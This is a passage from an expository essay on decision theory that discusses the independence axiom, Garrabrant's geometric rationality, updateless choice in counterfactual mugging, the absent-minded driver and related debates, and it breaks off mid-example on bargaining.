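The geometric average of two equally weighted values is the square root of their product. Garrabrant's series of posts *Geometric Rationality* (2022), which he began the month before his comment on utility, is about methods that tend to maximize geometric averages. They include Nash bargaining and Kelly betting, in which a gambler stakes the fraction of her wealth that maximizes its long-run growth rate.

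Some of these methods are compatible with expected utility. Maximizing the geometric average of your wealth is the same as maximizing its expected logarithm, so a Kelly bettor has a logarithmic utility function. *On The Independence Axiom* recommends ergodicity economics, which also aims at long-run growth, as a rational way to violate independence. One commenter objected for this reason, saying that such an agent has a fixed objective and changes only its bets as circumstances change.

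In *Geometric Rationality Is Not VNM Rational*, Garrabrant defines an agent that does violate the axiom. It has one or more utility functions, each with a weight. It calculates a lottery's expected utility under each function, then takes the weighted geometric average of the results. If it has only one utility function, it maximizes expected utility. If it has more than one, it may strictly prefer a lottery to every outcome the lottery could produce, as the parent does. An expected utility maximizer never has that preference. The parent has one utility function for each child and weights them equally.

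Garrabrant gives the example of a married couple, Alice and Bob, whom he treats as a single agent choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and since Bob's preference is stronger, they would move to Boston if those were the only options. But Bob has an 80% chance of being offered a job in California. He would much prefer California to either city, while Alice likes it about as much as Boston. They agree to go to California if he gets the offer and to Atlanta if he doesn't.

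For example, Alice might assign a utility of 1 to Atlanta and 0.5 each to Boston and California, while Bob assigns 0.2 to Atlanta, 0.5 to Boston and 1 to California.

| Policy | Alice | Bob | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Boston | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

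Boston is better than Atlanta when California isn't involved, but Atlanta is the better fallback when there is an 80% chance of California. This reversal violates the independence axiom, because the chance of California is the same under both policies.

Suppose that Bob doesn't get the job, and someone offers to let Alice and Bob move to Boston instead of Atlanta for a penny. They decline, because Bob does very well in the worlds where he gets the job, which makes up for doing badly in this one. A couple who conditioned on the bad news and applied their formula again would accept, since Boston scores higher than Atlanta.

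Alice and Bob don't need to have made a plan. In a second version, they have accepted the job and never discussed a fallback. Overnight, the job loses its funding and the employer withdraws the offer. The couple ask what they would have agreed to if they had considered this possibility, and move to Atlanta. This makes them updateless, not just resolute in McClennen's sense.

The example assumes that Bob can't compensate Alice. Garrabrant agrees that if Bob could transfer utility to her at a fixed rate, they should maximize the sum of their utilities and arrange a side payment. He had the couple decide something as large as where to spend their lives so that compensation wouldn't obviously be possible. He also thinks that a single person can reasonably treat her own conflicting preferences the way this couple treats theirs.

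### Consistent updating in economics

Economists were asking whether an agent could stay consistent without expected utility well before anyone proposed UDT. By 1991 their answers ranged from Machina's view that dynamic consistency places no restrictions on preferences to Hammond's result that it permits only expected utility. Dekel and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different assumptions. Requiring the agent to apply the same formula after part of the uncertainty has resolved rules out many kinds of preference that Machina's approach allows.

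Keeping those preferences makes planning harder. Jaffray (2013) explains in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* that an agent who gives up separability can no longer find the best plan by solving the last choice first and working backwards. Jaffray proposes methods in which the agent's successive selves cooperate to avoid money pumps and dominated plans, while keeping the calculations manageable.

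In 1993, Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton showed that, under some further axioms, if an agent's choices reflect views about which events are more likely, and it can update consistently, a single prior must represent those views. The agent doesn't have to maximize expected utility with that prior. For example, the parent with the treat is sure that her coin is fair, but she doesn't maximize expected utility.

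An agent without a single prior has more difficulty. Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or green in unknown proportions. You draw one ball and bet on red or black. In one game, you also win if the ball is green, whichever bet you made, and in the other you lose if it's green. Suppose you judge each bet by its lowest possible chance of winning. The proportion of black balls in the urn, b, could be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the proportion of green balls is 2/3 − b.

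| | Lowest chance if you bet on red | Lowest chance if you bet on black |
|---|---|---|
| Green wins, before the draw | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Green loses, before the draw | 1/3 | 0 |
| Either game, after hearing that the ball isn't green | 1/3 | 0 |

The last row comes from conditioning each possible prior on the news. In the game where green wins, you plan to bet on black. If you hear before betting that the ball isn't green, you switch to red.

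Not everybody thinks this inconsistency needs to be resolved. Bradley and Stefánsson defend the parent who keeps to her plan, but they don't extend the defense to this case. Learning that the ball isn't green changes how much you know about your odds, and they think sticking to the plan would mean ignoring that change. Hill (2020) argues that economists have formalized dynamic consistency incorrectly, and that a better formalization removes the conflict with preferences like these. As Bradley and Stefánsson explain his reasoning, someone who knows she will receive relevant news before betting is in a different situation from someone who must bet at once.

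If you want to carry out your original plan, one remedy is to use a larger set of priors. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) gives conditions under which an agent who judges by the worst case is dynamically consistent. Her set of priors must be rectangular, which means that if she combines the probability of each piece of news from one prior with the beliefs after the news from others, the result is always already in the set. For Ellsberg's urn, the enlarged set allows the chance of red to be anything from 1/9 to 1, although you know that a third of the balls are red. You would then plan from the start to bet on red in both games, which makes you consistent but loses the preference for known odds that you wanted to keep.

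In 2007, Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff found a way to keep it. Under their rules, you can apply Bayes' rule to only some of your priors, depending on the decision you face and the plan you made. In the game where green wins, for instance, you could keep just the priors on which at least 30 of the balls are black. After you learn that the ball isn't green, black's chance is at least 1/2, while red's could be as low as 1/3, so you bet on black as planned. In the other game, you could keep every prior and bet on red.

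Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of belief and learning that Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author known as Diffractor set out in 2020, has an update rule that keeps all the priors. For each one, the agent records how much it expected to gain in the branch that has been ruled out, and carries this forward as a constant. In the game where green wins, the constant is 2/3 − b. Without rescaling the probabilities, the two bets are worth

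red: 1/3 + (2/3 − b) = 1 − b, which could be as low as 1/3

black: b + (2/3 − b) = 2/3

so the agent bets on black. In the game where green loses, the constant is zero and the agent bets on red. Both choices match the plans it made before the draw.

An agent with a single prior has only one value of b, so the constant adds the same amount to both bets. The agent can drop the constant and choose as it would after ordinary conditioning. With several priors, the constant differs for each and can change which prior is the worst case, so the agent has to keep track of what it would have won in a branch it knows it isn't in.

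Garrabrant has considered replacing utility functions with similar mathematics. He would give agents a concave value function on lotteries, meaning one that never scores a mixture below the average score of its parts. The parent's square root is an example. As he understands it, infra-Bayesianism uses such a function to represent the worst case over a set of utility functions. He instead interprets it as a capacity for compromise, because an agent with such a function gets at least half the benefit from having what it wants half the time.

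## Whether updateless choice violates independence or only seems to

Garrabrant's married couple clearly violate the independence axiom. It is less clear whether an agent violates it just by paying Omega. Someone in the discussion of Garrabrant's comment on utility suggested that paying does violate it. If that were right, no agent could pay Omega and still maximize expected utility.

### A prize that depends on the choice

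The argument, with Nesov's numbers, is that refusing is better than paying when each is taken alone, because refusing keeps the $100. But when each option is mixed with Omega's prize, at 50% each, the mixture with paying is better than the mixture with refusing. Mixing the same prize into both options has reversed the preference, which violates independence.

But it isn't the same thing. Omega's prize is $10,000 for someone who would pay and nothing for someone who would refuse, as the person who made the suggestion also noticed. Independence applies only when both options are mixed with one fixed lottery C. Here is what each policy is worth before the toss, for three versions of Omega:

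| What Omega does on heads | Pay on tails | Refuse on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gives nothing to anybody | −$50 | $0 |
| Gives $10,000 to everybody | $4,950 | $5,000 |
| Gives $10,000 only to people who would pay on tails | $4,950 | $0 |

If Omega treats everybody alike on heads, the heads outcome C is the same whether the agent pays or refuses. Independence then requires the agent to refuse, and an updateless agent does refuse, because paying gains it nothing. It pays only if Omega rewards payers on heads. In that case, the agent is comparing a mixture that yields $10,000 on heads with one that yields nothing on heads, so the axiom doesn't apply because the mixtures don't share the same C.

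To find out whether the agent has a utility function, you have to compare whole policies. The policy of paying gives a 50% chance of gaining $10,000 and a 50% chance of losing $100. The policy of refusing gives $0 for certain. Plenty of expected utility maximizers, including cautious ones, would choose to pay. For example, someone whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth would pay as long as she owned more than about $101.

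The agent seems to violate independence only if you describe its choice by the outcomes still possible after tails. Under that description, no ranking of sums of money is consistent with both paying Omega and refusing to pay a stranger, whether or not the ranking satisfies independence. The agent violates separability, which it can do while still satisfying independence.

If "Ann gets it" and "Ben gets it" are the only outcomes, the parent with one treat ranks a coin toss above both of its possible results, which no expected utility maximizer does. By contrast, the policy of paying Omega has an expected value of $4,950, which lies between its possible results of −$100 and $10,000.

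So Garrabrant is right that an agent who pays loses the money-pump argument for independence, but she hasn't violated the axiom by paying.

### The exchange of March 2026

*On The Independence Axiom* makes the stronger claim that updateless decision theory and ergodicity economics, a separate line of research developed by Ole Peters and his collaborators, have both dropped independence. The post treats updating on an observation as formally the same as judging each branch by itself, which is what independence requires, so an agent that gives up one would also give up the other. It compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians spent two thousand years trying to derive from his other postulates before János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky built consistent geometries without it.

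A commenter wasn't convinced that UDT violates independence. The commenter wrote that it violates "common sense independence", in the same way that taking one box in Newcomb's problem violates common sense about choosing the best option. An agent carrying out a good policy might violate what a causal decision theorist would call independence. But when the agent chooses the policy, it still has a numerical utility function, defined over different things than the causal theorist's.

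The post's author agreed that a UDT agent's preferences among policies could satisfy independence, and that the apparent violations might come from looking at a policy one choice at a time. But he said he was criticizing the axiom as people use it in practice, when economists estimate somebody's attitude to risk from her choices or financial advisers recommend a portfolio. There may always be some higher level at which independence holds, but he questioned whether it is useful there.

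I don't think this rescues the claim about UDT. The lotteries in counterfactual mugging have sums of money as prizes, just as a portfolio does. An updateless agent differs from other agents in which lottery it thinks each choice leads to. In another comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, the author himself separates working out which lottery an action leads to from deciding how to value a lottery. He places the dispute between causal, functional and updateless theories under the first problem and the dispute over independence under the second. He calls the two problems orthogonal, and says you could combine functional decision theory with expected utility. If so, an agent's willingness to pay Omega is very little evidence about whether it should satisfy independence.

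The post also notes that many theories of choice weaken independence, including John Quiggin's rank-dependent utility and Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's cumulative prospect theory. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that these two, as far as he recalled, describe how people choose, not how they should. The author replied that he was pointing to the pattern, regardless of each theory's purpose. But a theory that has to fit people's choices will drop independence whether people violate it reasonably or by mistake, so the pattern is weak evidence that violating it is reasonable. Thornley did mention Lara Buchak as an exception, because she defends a version of rank-dependent theory as an account of rational choice.

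### Whether long-run growth violates the axiom

Ergodicity economics starts from the difference between averaging over many people and following one person through time. Suppose you have $100, and in every round a fair coin either raises your wealth by 50% or cuts it by 40%. Your expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss leave you with $90, so if you keep playing, you will almost certainly lose nearly everything. When gains multiply, ergodicity economists judge bets by the logarithm of wealth, so they would reject this bet.

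Now suppose you win $50 or lose $40 in every round, however much you have. These gains add up instead of multiplying, and one person's average gain over time approaches the average over many people, so ergodicity economists judge the bet by dollars and accept it.

According to *On The Independence Axiom*, an agent that follows this method violates independence because how it judges bets depends on the whole process it is in. The agent judges everything by the logarithm of wealth if the common component C is a process in which wealth multiplies, but by dollars if C is a process in which gains add up. Changing C could therefore reverse its preference between A and B.

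The commenter who had earlier objected that such an agent has a fixed objective then argued that someone who simply maximizes the expected logarithm of her final wealth would choose the same bets, and she satisfies independence. The author answered that the two choose differently when gains are additive. They can, since with $100 she would turn down an even chance of winning $50 or losing $40, and would accept it only once she had more than $200. The commenter replied that the difference disappears when bets are small compared with wealth, and that when bets are large, she is better at making her wealth grow. Someone who started with $100 and kept taking the bet would have a one in eight chance of losing the first three times and ending up $20 in debt.

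The first round of each game offers the same lottery, in which you start with $100 and finish with either $150 or $60. An agent that plays one game and refuses the other therefore isn't ranking lotteries over its wealth after one round. The games differ in their later rounds, which give different lotteries over final wealth. The author agreed that the agent's preference is about both wealth and the process that produces it. He wrote that you could save independence by treating the process as part of the outcome, but then it would hold only by definition.

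One commenter argued that the method instead violates completeness, because no single way of measuring wealth suits both games, so it can't compare them. The author proposed measuring each game in its own way, but that means comparing a rate of growth with a number of dollars. Another commenter pointed out that sticking to a plan doesn't show that the agent gives up separability, since expected utility maximizers also stick to their plans. Showing that would require a case where the agent would choose differently if it reconsidered partway through, and the commenter found none in the post.

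The author's other example concerns a safety net. You have a 90% chance of getting C and a 10% chance of getting whichever of two options you choose now. One is an even chance of doubling or halving your wealth, and the other is a certain $5,000. He argued that you can take the risk if C is $1,000,000 but should choose the $5,000 if C is nothing. A commenter replied that C doesn't protect you from the loss. Whatever C is, the risky option gives you a 5% chance of halving your wealth, and when that happens you don't get the $1,000,000.

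The safety net also doesn't explain Allais's results. People choose the safe option when the common 89% chance pays $1,000,000 and the risky option when it pays nothing, but the argument supports the opposite choices.

### Redescribing the outcomes

Thornley defends the people in Allais's problem without giving up independence. Someone who turns down a certain $1,000,000 and ends up with nothing may be far more disappointed than someone who was probably going to get nothing anyway. Thornley counts "nothing, with extra disappointment" as a different outcome from "nothing". The two choices then no longer share a component, so the preferences can satisfy independence.

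The disappointment has to be severe, however. Give nothing a utility of 0, $1,000,000 a utility of 1 and $5,000,000 a utility of 1.2. A 10% chance of $5,000,000 is then worth 0.12, which is better than an 11% chance of $1,000,000, worth 0.11. If the disappointment has a utility of −D, the lottery that most people reject in favor of a certain $1,000,000 (10% for $5,000,000, 89% for $1,000,000 and 1% for nothing) is worth

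0.10 × 1.2 + 0.89 × 1 − 0.01 × D = 1.01 − 0.01 × D

so you should take the certain $1,000,000 only if D is above 1. In other words, the disappointment must be worse than winning $1,000,000 is good. If $5,000,000 has a utility of 2, it must be more than nine times as bad.

A commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* suggested testing this defence by giving the money to a charity and never telling the chooser how much it received, since people can't be disappointed by a result they never learn. If people still made the same two choices, that would suggest they really do violate independence. Thornley liked the idea but didn't know of any such study. One reader said he would still make the usual choices because a badly funded charity greatly needs its first million, but when he imagined the prizes as $10 and $50 for a friend, he chose the riskier gamble both times. His answers may therefore reflect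 how much he thinks the charity needs the money and show little about independence.

The post's author objects to the whole strategy. If feelings, context and the history of a decision can all count as part of an outcome, then no choice could violate independence, so the axiom can't show that anyone has made a mistake. If outcomes are only things like money or lives saved, the axiom does rule out some choices, but people make them. In his view, defenders of the axiom switch between these two versions as it suits them.

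Gustafsson's rule falls between them, on which two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between the two. So if it's reasonable to mind disappointment, an outcome with disappointment differs from one without it. He handles the parent with one treat much as Fallenstein handles the parent with the old car. If her preference for a coin toss is rational, getting the treat fairly and getting it unfairly are different outcomes, and she satisfies independence. But he doesn't count "a penny poorer, when I could have kept the penny" as a different outcome from "a penny poorer", because he regards the lost chance as a sunk cost.

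This rule gives independence some force, but only if you already know what it is reasonable to care about, which the axiom alone can't determine. An updateless agent and Gustafsson could agree on both independence and the rule and still disagree about whether the parent, the Allais chooser or anyone else has violated the axiom, because they disagree about whether lost possibilities matter.

Redescribing the outcomes also makes the theorem harder to apply, because the agent would have to rank lotteries that give her "nothing, after turning down a certain million" in situations where nobody offered her a million. No set-up could produce such lotteries, as in the case of staying off the mountain.

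The person who pays Omega chooses between policies that are lotteries over only sums of money. She satisfies independence without needing to assign any value to regret, fairness or being the sort of person who pays.

### Gustafsson's dilemma

Independence poses a harder problem for an agent who does violate it and relies on sticking to a plan to avoid being exploited. Thornley pressed Gustafsson's objection to this strategy. Gustafsson's book distinguishes six ways of being resolute and rejects them all. Suppose you are the resolute chooser at Yudkowsky's switch. After tails, you leave it at B because you planned to, although you would have chosen A if there had been no coin toss.

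If you still prefer A, you are acting against your own preference, which Gustafsson considers irrational. The plan may have been the best way to get what you wanted when you adopted it, but if you now want something else more, it no longer is.

The other possibility is that adopting the plan made you prefer B. Then you aren't acting against your preference, but you escape the money pump only by giving up the preferences you were supposed to defend. Gustafsson adds that changing your preferences is an extra option that the original problem didn't include. If it is available, an exploiter could charge more for it than it would save you, such as a dollar to avoid losing a penny, and you would have no reason to take it.

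*On The Independence Axiom* replies on behalf of ergodicity economics that the agent's preference is about its whole path through time. The agent prefers the same strategy at every step, so it neither acts against a preference nor changes one. An updateless agent can make the same reply about policies. Before the toss, she ranked the policy of leaving the switch at B highest, and she still does after seeing tails. Nor could adopting a plan have changed what she wants, because she would follow the best policy even if she had never thought about it before.

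One commenter asked whether someone who picks the gamble with B, and leaves the switch at B after tails, still prefers A to B in any sense. Another answered that she does, in the sense that she would choose A if A and B were her only options in a single decision. That seems right, but it describes a different situation. Showing that she acts against her preference at the switch requires assuming that the same preference applies after a coin toss, which is the separability premise again.

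The essay *On Money-Pump Arguments* makes this criticism of Gustafsson. It argues that his case against resolute choice, like his case against using foresight to escape money pumps, depends on separability, and that separability is false because agents need to reject it to do well in some decision problems. I think the essay is right that Gustafsson relies on separability. When he says that your preferences among the remaining prospects include everything you care about, he leaves no room for caring about a branch that is no longer possible. The essay's argument against separability is less helpful here, because rejecting separability benefits you when a predictor rewards you for it, and no outcome at Yudkowsky's switch depends on a prediction.

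So the reply answers the dilemma but does little to defend the agent's preferences, because a preference over policies can be stable and still be bad. Someone who pays both pennies at the switch could say that she ranked this policy highest all along. She hasn't changed her preferences or acted against them, but her ranking is still foolish, because leaving the switch alone dominates that policy.

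The person who leaves the switch at B has a better case, because she doesn't choose a dominated policy. A money-pump argument is supposed to prove that her preferences are irrational, so she can block it by showing that she never pays for something she could have kept for free. She doesn't have to prove that everybody should share her preferences. But if she says "I have always ranked policies that way", she only describes her preference and doesn't explain why the value of a certain $1,000,000 should depend on what would have happened on heads.

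Other agents can say more to justify their choices. The person who pays Omega can say that $10,000 depended on her answer. Alice and Bob can say that Atlanta makes up for how well Bob would have done if he had got the job. For preferences like those in Allais's problem, a commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* cited Buchak's analogy between your possible future selves and a population of people. You can reasonably prefer a more equal society to one with higher total welfare, so perhaps you can also give extra weight to the selves who do badly.

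This suits an updateless agent unusually well, because after seeing tails she still cares about the self who saw heads. But Samuelson's point still counts against it. People in an unequal society all exist and have to live with what the others get, while at most one of your possible selves will exist to receive anything.

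## Whether conditioning must be given up, and at what cost

Only one of your possible selves will exist, but that matters less if refusing to pay leaves each of them worse off. Chris Leong and the LessWrong user cousin_it independently came up with such a case, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, according to LessWrong's article on counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a fair coin, tells you how it landed and asks you for $100 either way. It then gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

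| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Always refuse | $0 | $0 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | +$10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 |

Someone who always pays ends up $9,900 ahead in both worlds, while someone who looks at the coin, disregards the other outcome and keeps her $100 gains nothing in either. Always paying does better in both worlds, so the comparison doesn't depend on their probabilities.

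That isn't a complete argument for always paying, because the last two policies each do $100 better than always paying in one of the worlds. If the coin had more than about a 99% chance of landing heads, paying only on tails would have the highest expected value. Dominance rules out always refusing, but you still need a prior, or some other way of weighing the worlds, to choose among the remaining policies.

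Leong's post *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), prompted by Garrabrant's argument against utility, raises the penalty in the earlier case from $1,000 to $1 million of damage. As before, Omega asks for $1 and punishes anyone who would have refused had the coin landed the other way. Omega also seals its prediction in an envelope before it speaks to you.

One commenter still refused, explaining, "Every route to me getting punished goes through my non-existent alter." Another replied that the prediction is a fact about the actual world. The refuser had just announced how he makes such decisions, so he should have expected the envelope to contain bad news. I think this reply is right, because the envelope and the damage are real even though Omega's prediction is about a hypothetical situation.

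### What the two-sided case leaves open

An agent can condition on the coin and still pay here. Suppose you see heads and rule out tails. You can still be uncertain what Omega predicted, and if you reason the same way whatever the coin shows, paying now is good evidence that you would have paid on tails. An evidential decision theorist who believes this expects $9,900 from paying and nothing from refusing, so she pays to benefit herself in the actual world. A causal decision theorist refuses because she thinks that nothing she does now can change what she would have done on tails.

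LessWrong's article reports a distinction between "all-upside" cases, where choosing updatelessly gets you a better result in your present situation, and "mixed-upside" cases, where the benefit goes to other possible selves. Newcomb's problem and the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma are all-upside, but the original counterfactual mugging is mixed-upside. Somebody could therefore consistently pay in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma and refuse to pay in the original counterfactual mugging.

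The evidential theorist needs her two answers to be linked. Suppose Omega asks for $100 on heads but $200 on tails. Always paying still beats always refusing, by $9,900 on heads and $9,800 on tails. But because the requests now differ, she might suspect that she would agree to one and refuse the other. If she sees heads and is sure that she would have refused to pay $200, paying $100 gets her nothing. An agent that chooses a whole policy avoids this problem because it decides on both answers together.

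### The absent-minded driver

Matching the best policy by conditioning is harder when the agent can't tell where it is. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced the absent-minded driver to study this. The driver, described earlier, can't tell his two exits apart. He gets 0 for taking the first, 4 for taking the second and 1 for missing both.

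Suppose first that he can't randomize. While planning his trip in a bar, he works out that always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1, so he plans to continue. Then he comes to an exit. His plan takes him past both exits, so he thinks there is an even chance that this is the second one, and exiting now seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2. He wants to change his plan, although he knew he would reach an exit and his preferences haven't changed. But if he is the sort of driver who exits, he would have left at the first exit, so this must be the first, and he should continue.

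Piccione and Rubinstein trace the puzzle to a conflict between two principles. The first is that you needn't reconsider an optimal plan unless your information or preferences change. The second is that you should always maximize your expected payoff given your current beliefs. An updateless agent follows the first principle, and an agent who conditions follows the second.

If the driver can randomize, his best plan is to continue with probability 2/3 at each exit, which is worth 4/3. Out of every three trips, he reaches the first exit three times and the second exit twice. So when he comes to an exit, it is natural for him to give a probability of 3/5 to its being the first. He can then compare his two actions, assuming that he will follow the plan if he comes to another exit:

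| | At the first exit (3/5) | At the second exit (2/5) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 0 | 4 | 8/5 |
| Continue | 2 | 1 | 8/5 |

Continuing at the first exit is worth 2 because the driver then has a 1/3 chance of getting 4 at the second and a 2/3 chance of getting 1. Averaged over which exit he might be at, exiting and continuing are both worth 8/5, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. He can form a belief about where he is, maximize expected utility with it and still follow the plan he made in the bar.

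This works only because he treats his behavior at the other exit as fixed. If he instead assumes that he will use his current probability at any later exit, then with the same belief he would rather continue with probability 1/3, which seems to be worth 9/5. But if he did that on every trip, he would average only 1. Piccione and Rubinstein calculate that the only plan such a driver would never want to change is to continue with probability 4/9, which is worth about 1.19 when evaluated at the bar. They find both assumptions about the other exit somewhat appealing and neither universally valid, though they call commitment to the best plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior."

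In the same issue of the journal, Aumann, Hart and Perry argued in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that there is no paradox. They agreed that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and on the road, but denied that this makes him inconsistent.

Piccione and Rubinstein also mention the more radical solution of no longer maximizing expected utility given one's beliefs when the probability of being in a place depends on what one does there. In Savage's theory, a state of the world has to be independent of the agent's act, but whether the driver is at the second exit depends on whether he continues at the first. UDT avoids this difficulty by calculating the expected utility of whole policies from the standpoint of a driver who hasn't yet set out.

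### Matching beliefs to a decision theory

Philosophers call the driver's way of forming beliefs thirding, after the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. A thirder says that Beauty, on waking, should give heads a probability of 1/3, because one in three wakings follows heads. A halver says 1/2, because she knew all along that she would wake up.

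A halver on the road would divide the probability of each trip equally among the exits he reaches on it. If he follows the best plan, a third of his trips end at the first exit, and the other two thirds also reach the second. He therefore gives being at the first exit a probability of 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3.

Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, study two ways of choosing on the road that people have proposed as alternatives to finding the best plan in advance. One combines causal decision theory with a general form of thirding. The other combines evidential decision theory with a general form of halving. The driver's case shows why it matters which belief goes with which theory:

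| | Causal (chooses for this exit only) | Evidential (chooses for both exits) |
|---|---|---|
| Thirding | Has no reason to leave the best plan | Continues with probability 0.53 |
| Halving | Would leave the best plan and continue for certain | Follows the best plan |

A causal theorist who is a halver values exiting at 1/3 × 4 = 4/3 and continuing at 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3, so he wants to continue every time. The evidential theorist thinks his current choice settles what he does at both exits. If he is also a thirder, he counts every trip that reaches the second exit twice and chooses a plan worth only 1.28. If he is a halver, he weights each trip by its probability from the bar, so his calculation is the same as the one he made there.

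Piccione and Rubinstein point out that halving can make people accept bad bets. Suppose a road is equally likely to have one exit or two, and you drive past whatever exits there are. At every exit, somebody offers you a bet that wins $1.10 if the road has only one exit and loses $1 if it has two. A halver considers the odds even and accepts each time, so he is equally likely to win $1.10 or lose $2. An evidential halver can avoid this because he realizes that if he accepts at one exit, he will accept at both.

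The best plan would have survived the causal thirder's test whatever the payoffs. Piccione and Rubinstein prove this for decision problems in general, and the driver's case shows why it is true. Imagine adjusting his plan so that he exits slightly more often. He reaches the first exit on every trip, and exiting there instead of continuing loses him 2. He reaches the second on two thirds of trips, and exiting there gains him 3. The net effect is proportional to

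1 × (−2) + 2/3 × 3 = 0

so the adjustment doesn't help. A thirder's probabilities, 3/5 and 2/5, are in the same ratio as 1 and 2/3. The driver on the road is therefore doing the same calculation, only rescaled. If he could find a better action at an exit, he could have improved the plan by making that action slightly more likely, so it wouldn't have been the best plan.

Causal reasoning with thirding never gives a driver reason to abandon the best plan, but it may not lead him to it. Suppose the first exit is worth 1, the second is worth 0 and missing both is worth 2. The best plan is to continue at both exits. But a driver who always exits is certain that he is at the first exit, and he expects that if he continued, he would leave at the second and get 0. He therefore has no reason to change his plan, and he exits and gets 1.

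An evidential halver avoids this problem because he considers continuing at both exits together. He can still fail when the choices he must coordinate follow different observations, as in the game where an agent must ask for the same amount of money on heads and on tails. UDT1.1 handles both cases by comparing whole policies.

### Whether you might be the simulation

A similar argument can give someone who conditions on observations a reason to pay in counterfactual mugging. Omega has to find out what you would do if the coin landed tails. Suppose that whenever the coin lands heads, Omega simulates you and tells the simulation that the coin landed tails. If you hear Omega say "tails", you might be the simulation, in which case the coin actually landed heads.

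Omega makes its speech once whichever way the coin lands, so a thirder thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real person. If she is the simulation, paying causes Omega to give the real person $10,000. If she is real, paying costs $100. She values paying at

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

which is what it was worth before the toss. Even a causal decision theorist would pay. She hasn't given up conditioning, because what she learned is that Omega told her "tails", not that the coin landed tails. Neal used the same idea to explain how causal decision theory might recommend taking one box.

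This works only if she cares about somebody else's money. A simulation can't spend $10,000, so if she cares only about what happens to her, she gains nothing by paying, whether she is simulated or real. The selfish person Dai worried about in Bomb would also refuse to pay Omega.

The argument also has the same weakness as the driver's. Suppose Omega runs two simulations on heads and awards the prize only if both pay. You think there is a 2/3 chance that you are a simulation. If you expect the other simulation to pay, paying is worth 2/3 × $10,000 − 1/3 × $100, or about $6,633. If you expect it to refuse, paying can't win the prize and costs you about $33 on average, so you refuse. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling, although all your copies do far better if they pay.

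A more serious difficulty is that some predictors don't simulate anybody. Omega might prove a theorem about your source code, or just notice that people like you usually pay. Garrabrant devised a card game that doesn't need a supernatural predictor. You draw a card, equally likely to be high or low, and you may show it to your opponent. She then honestly states her probability that the card is high. Suppose you lose the square of that probability in dollars. She is very good at predicting your strategy, but she can't see you once you have drawn.

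If you show only your low cards, you lose nothing on them, but the other player can tell that any hidden card is high. You then lose a dollar on each high card, which averages 50 cents a game. If you never show a card, she always says 50% and you lose 25 cents every game. But once you have drawn a low card, showing it would save you 25 cents, so an agent who conditions on the card will show it. According to LessWrong's article, Garrabrant prefers this game to counterfactual mugging because counterfactual mugging feels like a trick, whereas here you create the same kind of situation yourself to withhold information.

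You can't reason in this game that you might be a simulation with a low card, because your opponent may know your strategy only from people you have played before. Notes on how you play cards don't contain a person wondering whether her card is really low, even if "simulation" is stretched to cover any accurate reasoning about you. With predictors like this, an agent who drops every world her observations rule out can't recover the updateless choice by adjusting her beliefs about where she is, because there is only one place she could be.

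### An agent with a bad prior

So to act well in these cases, the agent has to keep weighing worlds it has ruled out, using its prior probabilities. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a page Demski edited in 2026, says that UDT works well in clearly defined problems with high prior probability, "but in some senses, does not learn."

An updateless agent responds to new facts, and in ordinary problems it makes the same choices as an agent with the same prior who conditions. If evidence would eventually stop a bad prior from affecting one agent's choices, it would do the same for the other's. A bad prior is a danger to the updateless agent when branches affect each other, because the agent then keeps using probabilities that it would no longer accept as a description of the world.

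Demski's defense of open-minded updatelessness begins with a version of counterfactual mugging that makes giving up conditioning uncomfortable. You pay Omega $100 after it tells you that the coin landed tails. A week later Omega asks again, explaining that it is using the same coin toss. Your prior still gives heads and tails a probability of one half each, so the expected utility calculation hasn't changed and you pay again.

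If Omega comes every week for a year and you always pay, you lose $5,200. You would have won $520,000 had the coin landed heads, so the policy of paying has an expected value of $257,400 under your prior, and you have no reason to stop. Many people who would pay once might hesitate to keep paying forever, although the argument for each payment is the same. Under the moving cutoff that Demski proposes, the agent eventually includes the result of the toss in its prior and then refuses to pay.

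Martín Soto made a broader case against relying on updatelessness in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). He was responding to people who expect superintelligent AI systems to avoid certain conflicts with each other because they "will just be Updateless". Soto accepts that updatelessness is exactly what you need if you have a prior and simply want to maximize expected value according to that prior. But he thinks updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, because they can get trapped by their priors and fail to coordinate with each other.

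A bargaining problem shows how both things could happen. You and another negotiator must each hold firm or give way. If you hold firm and she gives way, you gain $10. If you both hold firm, the deal collapses and you each lose $100. If you give way, you get nothing. Suppose some negotiators are predictors, who hold firm only against people who would give way in response, while others are stubborn and hold firm against everybody.

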